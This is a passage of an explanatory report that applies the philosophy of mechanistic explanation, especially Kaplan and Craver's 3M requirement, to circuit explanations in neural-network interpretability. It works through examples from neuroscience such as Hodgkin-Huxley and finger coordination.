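# Can the model-to-mechanism mapping (3M) criteria certify circuit explanations of neural networks?

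## What are mechanistic explanations and neural network circuits?

A mechanistic explanation describes the parts that produce a phenomenon, what those parts do and how they fit together. Biologists explain muscle contraction and protein synthesis this way, and since the 1990s philosophers of science have tried to state the conditions such an explanation must meet. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that studies trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers. Its researchers try to identify the internal components that produce a given behaviour. They often report the result as a circuit, which is a set of components and connections, usually drawn as boxes and arrows.

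In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed the model-to-mechanism mapping (3M) requirement for explanatory models in neuroscience. Roughly, a model's variables must correspond to features of a real mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables must correspond to causal relations. Neural network circuits seem like natural candidates for the same test. Whether they meet it depends on what mechanisms and circuits are, and the two ideas developed in separate literatures.

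### Phenomenon, part, activity, organisation

The philosopher Stuart Glennan published one of the first definitions of a mechanism in 1996, and many competing definitions followed within a decade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), they have little in common beyond the idea that a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon.

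The greenhouse effect illustrates these terms. The phenomenon is the behaviour or capacity to be explained, here the trapping of the sun's heat near the Earth's surface. The parts are the sun, the Earth and the gases of the atmosphere. Their activities are what they do. The sun emits visible and ultraviolet light, which passes through the air. The warmed Earth emits infrared, which the greenhouse gases absorb. Organisation is the arrangement that lets these activities produce the effect. The gases surround the Earth, and would trap none of that heat if they were stored in underground tanks instead.

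A mechanistic explanation starts with a phenomenon, which determines what belongs to the mechanism. For example, the atmosphere carries sound, but an account of the greenhouse effect leaves sound out. Likewise, a researcher who misdescribes a neural network's behaviour will look for the wrong parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the search for a mechanism typically begins with careful study of behaviour, including odd cases and breakdowns, and that interpretability researchers have done too little of this.

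A mechanism's parts need not be compact or sit in one place. There is also no single correct level at which to find them. For example, a neuron's firing is an activity of a part in one mechanism, and the firing has its own mechanism, which involves ion channels opening and closing.

Philosophers distinguish etiological explanations, which cite what caused something, from constitutive explanations, which describe how it comes about. For example, a balloon expands when heated. Citing the heating gives an etiological explanation, while a constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside move faster and hit the rubber harder. Circuits are supposed to provide constitutive explanations by describing what goes on inside a network between prompt and answer.

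### Why a barometer does not explain a storm

A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because low atmospheric pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm. Examples like this seriously weakened the covering-law account of explanation, which Carl Hempel and other logical empiricists defended. On that account, to explain an event is to derive it from a general law and some prior conditions. A reliable generalisation from barometer readings to storms seems to allow such a derivation, even though the reading does not explain the storm.

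By moving a barometer's needle, someone who knew no meteorology could discover that its reading does not cause storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who sets the dial according to a randomising device, so that its position no longer depends on the pressure. The correlation with storms then disappears. On the interventionist view of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, a cause differs from a mere correlate because some suitable change to the cause would change the effect.

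The intervention must be "suitable" because some manipulations make C look like a cause of E when it isn't. If an experimenter sets the dial according to the pressure, the dial will still predict storms. In a drug trial, patients given a pill may recover because the experience of receiving it helps them, even though the drug itself does nothing. An intervention in the strict sense is therefore a surgical change, one that can affect E only through C.

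A perfectly accurate summary can also fail to explain. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* uses the old example of someone who explains why opium makes people sleepy by citing the generalisation that it does. A complete table of a chatbot's prompts and answers would have the same defect, because it would predict every answer without showing how the chatbot arrives at it.

### Mutual manipulability

Interventions show that one thing causes another, but they are harder to interpret for the parts of a mechanism, because the parts help make up the phenomenon. Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* proposed mutual manipulability as a way to tell a mechanism's working parts from things that merely happen to be present. To show that a part is relevant, an experimenter changes the part and finds that the phenomenon changes, and also brings about or alters the phenomenon and finds that the part changes.

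Suppose certain neurons fire when a person does mental arithmetic. In the top-down experiment, researchers give the person sums to do and record the neurons. In the bottom-up experiment, they suppress the neurons and check whether the person can still do the sums. Blood flow in the brain shows why both experiments are necessary. It reliably rises during mental tasks, so it passes the top-down test. But blood flow is a correlate, much like the barometer, because, as Craver argues, preventing the rise does not prevent the person from performing the task. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) discusses this argument.

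Critics quickly found a flaw in the test. Nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts at the same time. A top-down manipulation therefore always affects the parts by a route that does not go through the phenomenon, which a surgical intervention must not do.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, responded by redescribing the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output. A part is relevant if it lies causally between the two, which three experiments together establish. In the first, researchers start the input while blocking the part, and the output changes or fails to appear. In the second, they stimulate the part directly, and the output appears. In the third, they start the input and observe both the output and activity in the part. The activity in the first two experiments must match the activity in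 the third in kind and roughly in amount, which rules out effects that a part has only under absurd levels of stimulation.

A component that passes the revised test counts as part of the mechanism, but one that fails may still be a part. For example, each of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one has no effect, even though both are parts of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini object that the test therefore cannot show what does *not* belong to a mechanism, and that it turns the relation between part and whole into ordinary causation. The second objection matters little for the study of neural networks, but the first is important because anyone who draws a circuit leaves out most of the network and should justify doing so.

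### What a neural network consists of

Interpretability researchers usually call the trained system "the model", but philosophers use the same word for a representation of a system. From here on, "network" means the trained system, and "model" means an equation, diagram, program or other network that someone offers as an account of it.

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results. In many networks, it then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. This output is called the neuron's activation. For example, if the incoming numbers are 2 and 1 and the weights are 3 and −4, the sum is 2 and so is the activation. If the second incoming number rises to 2, the sum is −2 and the activation is zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use, but activations vary with the input. Neurons are arranged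 in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones.

Current chatbots are built on transformers, networks that combine ordinary neurons with components called attention heads. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to the positions available to it, then computes a weighted average of information from them. In a sentence about a cat, a head might carry information from "cat" to a later "it". Blocks of ordinary neurons, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), then transform the numbers at each position separately.

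Heads and MLPs both add their output to the stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after any layer is a plain sum:

stream = input embedding + outputs of all attention heads so far + outputs of all MLPs so far

The embedding is the list of numbers each token starts with. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can pick out one component's contribution and remove or replace it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a simple case in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the network predicts C. In the first layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C carries the information that B preceded it. In the second layer, an induction head at the final B puts most of its attention weight on the position whose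 record matches B, which holds C, and copies C into the prediction.

### Ablation and activation patching

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recommends testing such an explanation as an interventionist would, by altering specific parts of the supposed mechanism piece by piece to learn what each contributes. Researchers have two standard ways of doing this.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by fixing its output at zero or at its average over many inputs. If this account of the previous-token head is correct, ablating the head should leave the induction head with no record to match, and the network should stop predicting C.

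Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it took on a different input. For example, we can run the network on A B D A B, where the right continuation is D, and store the induction head's output at the last position. We then run the network on A B C A B and insert the stored output. If this head carries the identity of the token to copy, the prediction should move from C towards D. To test the previous-token head, we can store its output on an input such as A E C A B, where E comes before C instead of B. Patching that output into the run on A B C A B should sharply lower the probability of C, because no position then records that B came before it.

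In both procedures the researcher chooses a score, such as the network's preference for C over some alternative, and subtracts the score after the change from the score before it. If the preference drops from 9 to 2, the component's effect on that input is 7. This effect depends on the replacement value, so using zero, an average or a value from another run can produce three different effects for the same head.

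Neuroscientists would recognise these methods. Ablating a head is a bottom-up experiment, and feeding the network a repeated sequence while recording its heads is a top-down one. Experimental conditions are far better than in a brain, because a researcher can read every activation and set it to any value. The 2021 version of Craver's test fits especially well, since a network's behaviour is already a relation between inputs and outputs. The kidney problem also applies to networks. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways, so an ablation without effect does not show that the component contributes nothing.

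### Circuits and circuit claims

The circuits programme began with image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the network InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of understandable features, where a feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for some property of the input. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and the third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper compared these to the three claims of Theodor Schwann's 1839 cell theory, and noted that the last of Schwann's claims was badly wrong.

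In one circuit described by Olah and colleagues, a neuron in a middle layer detects cars. It is excited by wheels in the lower part of its input window and car windows in the upper part. In a second circuit, a family of neurons detects curves, each at its own orientation, using input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues tested their understanding of the second circuit by setting all its weights by hand, following the algorithm they believed they had found. The hand-built detectors behaved much like the trained ones, though the researchers acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. They consider circuits falsifiable because anyone who understands one should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

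Later work studied language, including a much-discussed circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, and the definition of a circuit became looser. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as any subgraph of a network's computation whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are flows of information. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the field "largely a qualitative science" that still relies on human judgement.

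The word "circuit" is also used in two ways. Olah and colleagues use it for the actual features and weights in part of the network. Barez and colleagues treat a circuit as a way to describe a mechanism, which sounds more like the diagram. Hochstein blames much of the philosophical dispute over mechanisms on this kind of shift between things in the world and representations of them. In this report, a circuit is the subset of components and connections in the network, and the circuit diagram is the model of it. A *circuit claim* is the statement that a named circuit is the mechanism of a named behaviour in a named network. An example is the claim that the previous-token head and the induction head are the mechanism by which this two-layer transformer continues repeated sequences.

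That claim goes well beyond the finding that ablating a head hurts performance, because a researcher can locate one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Yet the field's own stated aims require claims this strong. Williams and colleagues hold that interpretability researchers ultimately want mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as one whose explanations must be causal-mechanistic, falsifiable and about real entities.

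Philosophers disagree over whether the explanation is the mechanism itself or the model of it. Those who favour the mechanism hold that a model is good only insofar as it describes the right mechanism. A circuit diagram has perhaps a few dozen boxes, none of which computes anything, while the network has millions or billions of weights. If the diagram is a model, what must it share with the network to explain it?

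## What does the 3M requirement ask of a model?

Kaplan and Craver's answer has two clauses, which Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes in full. In a successful explanatory model:

- (a) the variables correspond to "components, activities, properties, and organizational features" of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon;
- (b) the dependencies among these variables correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

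A variable is any quantity in the model that can take different values, and a dependency is a rule that links one variable's value to another's. In a model of an old-fashioned thermostat, for example, room temperature determines how far a metal strip bends, and the bend determines whether the heater is on. Clause (a) requires a real strip inside the device. Clause (b) requires the strip's bend to control the heater, so that someone who bent it by hand would switch the heater. If the device has a digital sensor instead, the model may still predict perfectly when the heater comes on, but its middle variable, the bend, corresponds to nothing in the device.

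Clause (b) is necessary because an equation has no causal direction. The formula for a pendulum can be used to calculate its period from its length, or its length from its period. Craver (2006) points out in *When mechanistic models explain* that the length affects the period but not the reverse.

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan and Craver argued against "dynamicists", who hold that equations for how behaviour changes over time can explain it without reference to the brain's parts. They replied that such a model describes a phenomenon but doesn't explain it unless the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Kaplan took the same view of computational models in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (2011).

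### Two fingers and one equation

The dynamicists' favourite example is an experiment in which a person moves both index fingers, bending one while straightening the other, and gradually speeds up. At a critical pace, the fingers spontaneously switch to bending and straightening together. If the fingers start out moving together, they don't switch at any pace.

Haken, Kelso and Bunz published a model of this behaviour in 1985. It has one variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far apart the two fingers are in their cycles. When they move together φ is 0, and when they alternate it is π (half a cycle). In the simplified form that Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, derive, the equation is:

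dφ/dt = −sin φ − 2k sin 2φ

The left-hand side is the rate at which the relative phase changes. The number k falls as the pace rises. At both φ = 0 and φ = π the right-hand side is zero, so either pattern would continue forever if nothing disturbed it. Real movements are never perfectly regular, however, so the question is whether a small deviation dies out. Close to π, the equation reduces to approximately:

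dφ/dt ≈ (1 − 4k)(φ − π)

If 1 − 4k is negative, the deviation shrinks, and if it is positive, the deviation grows. The switch should therefore come at k = 0.25. Suppose the fingers start 0.1 radians (about six degrees) away from perfect alternation:

| k | 1 − 4k | Deviation after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (slow) | −2 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 | −1 | 0.037 |
| 0.30 | −0.2 | 0.082 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.100 |
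| 0.10 (fast) | 0.6 | 0.182 |

At the fast pace the deviation keeps growing until the fingers move together. Close to φ = 0 the corresponding rate is −(1 + 4k), which is negative at every pace, so the fingers do not switch back when the person slows down. As the table shows, the model also predicts that just before the switch, at k = 0.30, the fingers take much longer to recover from a disturbance than they do at a slow pace. Because the model has such testable consequences, Fuchs and Kelso regard it as an elementary law of movement coordination.

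Kaplan and Craver nevertheless judge that the equation explains nothing about how people coordinate their fingers. The variable φ describes the fingers' behaviour, and k stands in for pace. Neither corresponds to a neuron, a muscle or a connection between them. Haken, Kelso and Bunz chose the two sine terms because they give the simplest equation that fits the observations, and Fuchs and Kelso themselves call it a "phenomenological model". The equation's wide scope also supports their judgement, because it describes the coordination of an arm with a leg, and even of two people who watch each other move, and these cases can hardly share all their parts.

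Whether a model meets clause (a) depends on what it is supposed to explain. Clause (a) allows for organisational features, and a defender could argue that the timing of one finger relative to the other is one of them. The relative timing of a drummer's hands would be part of the organisation in an account of how the drummer plays a roll. But here the relative timing is the phenomenon to be explained, and a variable that only tracks the phenomenon cannot also be part of its explanation.

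### The difference of Gaussians

Another of Kaplan and Craver's cases comes from vision. Retinal ganglion cells send the eye's signals to the brain, and each responds to light in a small patch of the visual field, its receptive field. Light in the centre of the patch excites the cell, while light in the surrounding ring inhibits it (some cells have the opposite arrangement). The standard formula subtracts a wide bell curve from a narrow one:

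S(x) = k_c exp(−x²/2r_c²) − k_s exp(−x²/2r_s²)

Here S(x) is the cell's sensitivity to light at distance x from the centre. In *Learning parallel and hierarchical mechanisms for edge detection*, k_c and k_s control the strength of the centre and the surround, and r_c and r_s control their widths. With strengths of 3 and 1 and widths of 1 and 3, the sensitivity is 2 at the centre, 0.87 at a distance of 1 and −0.39 at a distance of 2. So a spot of light that excites the cell at the centre inhibits it two units away. The formula works well for the ganglion cells called X cells but fails for another class, the Y cells.

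This formula comes closer to meeting 3M than the finger equation does, because its two terms at least suggest two kinds of input. But researchers obtain the four constants by fitting the curve to a cell's responses. The constant k_s summarises how strongly light in the surround suppresses the cell, but it doesn't specify which neurons deliver the suppression, or whether the subtraction happens in the ganglion cell or earlier. Nobody could use the formula to predict what would happen if one class of retinal neuron stopped firing. To explain the receptive field, a model would need variables for the cells that feed the ganglion cell and terms for the strength and sign of their connections.

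*Firing-rate based network modeling of the dLGN circuit* describes an addition of this kind at the next stage of the visual pathway, where relay cells pass signals from the eye to the cortex. The model contains a grid of ganglion cells, a layer of relay cells and a function that represents the direct synaptic input from the ganglion cells to the relay cells. With this function, researchers can ask how a relay cell would respond if that input weakened. But the model still uses only a descriptive formula for the ganglion cells. It is mechanistic about the relay cells and phenomenal about the cells that feed them, so whether it meets 3M depends on which phenomenon it is meant to explain.

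### Craver's grades of model

A model can also fall short of explaining in less obvious ways. Craver had distinguished several of them in 2006, using one of the most celebrated equations in biology. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of the action potential, the brief swing in voltage by which a neuron fires. They worked on the giant axon of the squid. Their equation adds up the currents across the cell's membrane:

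I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and all remaining ions. Each G is a maximum conductance, which measures how easily ions can cross, and V is the voltage relative to rest. The variables n, m and h change with voltage and time, and determine how much of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment.

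Craver's lowest grade consists of *phenomenal models*, which reproduce what a system does but reveal nothing about how it does it. He puts the equations for n, m and h in this class. Hodgkin and Huxley chose them to fit their measurements, and acknowledged that they could have used one variable for sodium instead of two. They called the result "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability".

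A *how-possibly model* describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, without good evidence that they exist. For example, Hodgkin and Huxley pictured a mechanism behind the expression m³h, in which sodium can cross at a given site only when three particles have moved into place and a fourth is not blocking the way. If each of the three is in place with probability m, and the blocker is absent with probability h, the chance that sodium can cross is m³h. With m = 0.5 and h = 0.6, that chance is 0.075, so the conductance is 7.5% of its maximum. But Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equation's success was no evidence for this mechanism, since very different equations would probably have predicted the voltage equally well.

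A *mechanism sketch* describes some real parts and leaves gaps. Hodgkin and Huxley knew that ions flow across the membrane when its permeability changes, which explains something, but they did not know how the permeability changes. Gaps are harmless as long as everyone remembers them. Craver worries that filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", all of which interpretability researchers use freely, can make a gap look like an explanation. Prominent scientists at biophysicists' annual meetings in the 1960s guarded against this by asking anyone who used the word "channel" to state first that it had no mechanistic implications.

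A *how-actually model* describes the parts, activities and organisation that actually produce the phenomenon. On Craver's account, biologists had such a model of the action potential once they found that ions pass through membrane proteins that change shape as the voltage changes. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, disputes the low grade for the 1952 model, arguing that it deliberately leaves out molecular detail to explain the behaviour of the whole cell.

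Craver's grades combine two scales, one running from a sketch to a complete description and the other from a conjecture to an account known to be true. A circuit diagram could therefore be incomplete even if everything it includes is right, as a sketch can be, or it could be detailed and wrong throughout, as a how-possibly model can be. Adding more boxes would help only with incompleteness.

### Do phenomenal models explain anything?

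James Woodward and Michael Rescorla have objected that mechanists reject too many explanations. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without mentioning molecules, and scientists routinely use it in explanations. The critics argue that if only descriptions of mechanisms explain, all these scientists must be mistaken.

Siegel and Craver (2023) reply in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that the critics have overlooked the difference between etiological and constitutive explanation. The gas law helps explain why a balloon burst under a hairdryer. At constant pressure, heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin expands it by a tenth, and a smaller rise would have expanded it less. As an answer to why gases expand when heated, though, the law only restates the expansion more precisely. On this view, 3M applies to constitutive questions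 like the second and was never meant to rule out answers to etiological questions like the first.

Siegel and Craver treat Rescorla's main example in the same way. Bayesian models of perception describe how the visual system combines prior expectations with the light that reaches the eye. Such a model can explain why a person saw a green circle on a particular occasion, but it cannot explain how the brain comes to follow Bayes's rule. Woodward's example is a type of neural network that retrieves a whole memory from a partial cue. He holds that the network is explanatory if it captures the dependency relations in real neural structures. Siegel and Craver agree, because a model that does this represents the mechanism's organisation, so it is not purely phenomenal, however much neural detail it omits.

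I think this reply succeeds against the gas law, but the critics did not invent the view they attacked.

 

In a 2011 passage that Ross quotes, Kaplan and Craver wrote that models explain "to the extent, and only to the extent," that they reveal a mechanism's causal structure, and they made no exception for etiological questions. The later version is more plausible, and it also gives the finger equation a modest role. The equation helps explain that a person's fingers switched at a certain moment because the pace had passed the critical value. It does not explain why the nervous system has a critical pace at all.

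Craver wants the deeper kind of explanation for a practical reason: a summary of behaviour is useful only until the system changes. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. They kept doing this after Povinelli turned the tube over, which put the trap on top and made it harmless. They had apparently learned a rule that worked without learning what the trap did.

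### How strong is the requirement?

Kaplan and Craver state 3M as a necessary condition, under which a model explains only if there is a plausible mapping. They also say that meeting the condition gives a model explanatory force, which sounds like a sufficient condition. The amount of force depends on how much of the model must map. Ross notes that they never make this fully explicit, and that Kaplan requires very little. On Kaplan's reading, at least one variable must correspond to at least one identifiable part, and the same minimum applies to the causal dependencies. The mistaken thermostat model comes close to meeting this standard, since the heater is real and the temperature does control it.

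The most defensible reading of 3M is that a mapping is necessary for constitutive explanation and sufficient for some explanatory content, but not for a good explanation. Whether more detail always improves a model is a separate dispute, and Siegel and Craver deny that 3M implies it does. A circuit claim needs more than a mapping with some explanatory content, because naming a circuit as the mechanism of a behaviour means claiming that every component and connection in the diagram is right. One correct attention head would not show that the rest are.

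A mapping can exist before anyone has reason to believe in it. Craver remarks that parts of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations turned out to correspond, imperfectly and by luck, to features of ion channels. 3M's two clauses concern the correspondence itself, whereas the word "plausible" concerns the evidence for it. In 1952 there was almost no such evidence, so nobody could have certified the model at the time.

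Craver's 2006 paper lists tests for whether a proposed part of a mechanism is real. A real part has a stable cluster of properties, can be detected by several independent methods, and can be used to change other things. It also exists under the conditions that matter for the explanation and is relevant to the phenomenon. Sodium channels meet all these tests. Biologists have purified them, sequenced them, recorded from them one at a time, and blocked them with drugs. For activities, the test is manipulation, as on the interventionist view of causation.

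Unusual conditions and side effects provide further evidence, because two proposed mechanisms can produce the same normal behaviour but differ in their side effects or in how they behave under unusual conditions. For example, when a sodium channel opens, a tiny amount of charge moves within it. This movement seems to play no role in the neuron's signalling, but any correct account of the channel has to be consistent with it. Craver concedes that there is no clear threshold at which a supposed part counts as a real one.

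A more serious gap is that neither clause specifies which mappings are allowed. The nervous system moves the fingers, so some complicated function of the firing of thousands of neurons should track the fingers' relative phase very closely. If that function counted as the counterpart of φ, the finger equation would meet clause (a). Kaplan and Craver clearly do not intend this, since they want φ to correspond to something in the mechanism that an investigator could pick out independently. But the word "correspond" does not exclude such a function, and Craver's checklist helps only once someone has proposed a candidate part. The temptation to use such a function is greater in an artificial network, because a researcher can record every activation and compute any function of them. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins later restricted the mapping itself in their extended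 version, 3M++.

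## Can a model explain while leaving out details of the mechanism?

Any mapping covers only what the model includes, and a circuit diagram leaves out nearly everything in the network. In a 2011 paper, Kaplan seems to treat such omissions as weaknesses in an explanation. In a passage that Ross quotes, Kaplan wrote that when a modeller adds relevant detail about the mechanism, "one correspondingly improves the quality of the explanation". Critics took mechanists to believe that more details are always better, which would mean that the best explanation of a neuron's firing describes every atom in the cell.

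Craver denies holding this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that in his 2006 paper he called an "ideally complete" explanation unwieldy and accepted that scientists omit details for good practical reasons. That defence justifies omission only by the limits of time and memory. Craver and Kaplan offered a stronger defence in 2020, arguing that much of what is true of a mechanism does not belong even in an ideal explanation, because it is irrelevant to the question.

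### All and only the relevant details

Craver and Kaplan judge whether a factor is relevant against a contrast between what happened and some alternative. "Why does this neuron's voltage peak at 30 millivolts rather than higher?" is therefore a more precise question than "Why does this neuron fire?" They call an explanation *Salmon-complete*, after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, if it contains all the factors relevant to the stated contrast and no others. A model can fall short of this standard by including irrelevant factors as well as by omitting relevant ones.

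Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, use the 30-millivolt question to show how researchers could find the relevant factors. Researchers would first identify the mechanism behind the actual spike and the possible mechanisms that would produce a higher peak. They would then list the differences between the actual mechanism and the most similar of these, and keep only the differences that all the higher-peaking mechanisms share. Nobody can survey every possible mechanism, so the procedure is an ideal to aim for.

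Hodgkin and Huxley's picture of the membrane suggests what the answer might look like. At the peak the voltage is momentarily steady, so the sodium current flowing in must equal the potassium current flowing out (ignoring a small leak). It follows that:

V_peak = (g_Na E_Na + g_K E_K) / (g_Na + g_K)

Each g is an ion's conductance at that moment, and each E is the voltage at which that ion would stop flowing. If these voltages are +55 millivolts for sodium and −75 for potassium, a peak of 30 requires a sodium conductance 4.2 times the potassium conductance, and a peak of 40 requires a ratio of 7.7. The neuron peaks at 30 rather than higher because the ratio is only 4.2.

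This answer works only if the ion concentrations are the same in both cases. With more sodium outside the cell, the peak would be higher at the same ratio. If the concentrations can vary too, the higher-peaking mechanisms share only a higher value of the whole expression, which just restates that they peak higher. A useful contrast therefore has to specify what stays fixed.

The answer also leaves out the structure of the channel proteins. That structure matters when we ask about a different contrast, such as why the sodium conductance soon falls instead of staying high. It falls because part of the protein swings into the channel and blocks it. This part always belongs to the mechanism of the spike, but we need to mention it only when answering some questions. As Krickel and colleagues put it, a component must be part of the mechanism to be relevant to an explanation, but being part of the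 mechanism is not sufficient.

### Thousands of channels, one current

In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, Levy argues that the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which Craver classified as a sketch, is better understood as an abstraction. A sketch has gaps because scientists don't yet know what belongs there, and they fill the gaps when they find out. Scientists leave details out of an abstraction because they think the details are unnecessary, so discovering those details later need not improve the model.

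On Levy's reading, the model assumes very little about how ions cross the membrane. There are many separate gates, each of which is open or shut and admits one kind of ion. Each gate opens and shuts at random, with a probability that depends on the voltage but not on the other gates. The expression m³h then gives the share of sodium gates that are open. If that share is 0.075 on average, chance has less and less effect as the number of gates grows:

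| Gates | Open on average | Typical variation | Variation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 2.6 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 750 | 26 | 3.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 75,000 | 263 | 0.35% |

A smooth equation can therefore describe the whole cell even though each gate behaves erratically. Levy calls this strategy *aggregative abstraction* and also finds it in epidemiology and population genetics.

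Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They could not detect the electrical trace that carrier molecules would have left if they had carried the ions across. They also found that temperature affects how fast the conductance changes but not its maximum, which makes sense if warmth speeds up the gates without adding to their number. Much stronger evidence came in 1980, when Sigworth and Neher published recordings from single sodium channels. The current through each channel jumped up and down in random steps, but the sum of several hundred recordings resembled the smooth current of a whole cell. Sigworth and Neher did not need to know the channel's structure to make this test.

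Levy concedes that the 1952 model does not explain how a gate opens. It explains how the states of many gates add up to a spike, and for that purpose the structure of the gates is irrelevant once their probabilities of opening are known. This is compatible with Craver and Kaplan's 2020 account. Levy's argument shows that a model need not include as much detail as possible, but it does not show that a model can omit relevant details. The argument also assumes that the gates open independently. If an open channel made its neighbours more likely to open, the variations would not cancel in the same way, and a model might have to include the channels' arrangement.

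### One equation for many kinds of neuron

Ross raises a harder problem, because the phenomenon to be explained occurs in many different cells. In 1948 Hodgkin injected currents of various strengths into crab neurons. Some, now called class I, fired slowly when the current was weak and sped up smoothly as it grew. Others, now called class II, stayed silent until the current was stronger, then fired at a rate that changed little as it increased further. Class I includes most neurons in the mammalian cortex as well as motor neurons in crustaceans. These cells differ greatly in their molecules, and there are over 100 types of potassium channel alone. The problem is to explain why they behave alike despite these differences.

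Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the central step of an answer in 1986. Neuroscientists begin with detailed models of different neurons and simplify each one. They replace a variable that changes very fast with the value it quickly approaches, which leaves one variable for the voltage and one for the processes that bring the cell back to rest. All the models of class I neurons then start firing in the same way. As the current grows, the resting state and the threshold for firing move together, merge and disappear. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that, near this transition, a change of variables turns every such model into the same equation:

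θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here r is the input current and θ is the neuron's position on a circle, where each lap is one spike. The left-hand side is the speed at which θ changes. With r = −0.25, the speed is zero at −53° and at 53°. The neuron rests at −53° and fires once if a disturbance pushes it past 53°. When r reaches zero, the two points meet, and when r is positive there is no resting point, so the neuron keeps firing. It fires √r/π times per unit of time, which is 0.03 for r = 0.01 and 0.06 for r = 0.04. The rate climbs smoothly from zero, as it does in class I neurons.

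Neither symbol corresponds to a part of a neuron, since θ describes the state of the whole cell and r describes an outside influence. The equation therefore fails 3M, and Craver would class it as a phenomenal model. Ross admits that the equation alone might be only a description. The explanation is the equation together with its derivation, which shows why the molecular differences can be ignored. The philosopher Robert Batterman calls this a *minimal model explanation*. A list of a rat neuron's channels may explain why that neuron is class I, but not why a crab neuron with different channels is also class I.

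Kaplan and Craver dismissed such similarities as "merely suggestive". Ross's example shows that neuroscientists sometimes want to explain the similarity itself, and that they can do so without describing any one mechanism. This is a serious problem for the claim that all explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic. But 3M can still be a condition on constitutive explanations of particular systems, because Ross accepts that a mechanism can explain why a single neuron is class I.

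The derivation begins with models that already share the transition from rest to firing, so it does not explain why so many different sets of channels produce that transition. Explaining that may require some molecular detail. Levy describes a model by John Connor and Charles Stevens that adds another potassium current to equations of the Hodgkin–Huxley type. With this current, the firing rate no longer jumps abruptly near the threshold. A single extra current could therefore explain why a particular neuron is class I rather than class II, and the shared equation has no term for that current.

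### Computations that recur across the brain

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that some models explain by showing what a computation is good for. Her main example is divisive normalisation, in which a neuron's response is its own input divided by the combined input to a group of neurons. In its simplest form:

R_i = D_i / (σ + ΣD_j)

D_i is the input that drives neuron i, the sum runs over the whole group, and σ is a constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose σ = 1 and two neurons receive inputs of 6 and 3. Their responses are 0.6 and 0.3. If both inputs become ten times stronger, the responses rise only to 0.66 and 0.33, so they still indicate which input is larger without reaching their maximum. If a third neuron with an input of 10 joins the original pair, the first neuron's response falls to 0.3, although its own input is still 6. The response of a neuron in the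 visual cortex falls in a similar way when an experimenter lays a second pattern of stripes over the one it prefers.

Neuroscientists have found normalisation in several sensory systems, including the fruit fly's sense of smell, and different biological processes can carry it out. Candidates include inhibition from neighbouring neurons and synapses that weaken with use. Chirimuuta concludes that normalisation is so common because it uses neurons efficiently, and that examining these processes does little to explain why it is so widespread.

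A simulation of the fly's olfactory system by Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010) illustrates the approach. They represented each type of neuron by a single number and included 24 of about 50 types. By varying the strength of normalisation, they found that normalisation boosted weak responses and made different neurons' responses less correlated. Both effects allow the same neurons to carry more information about smells, and the results fitted measurements from real flies.

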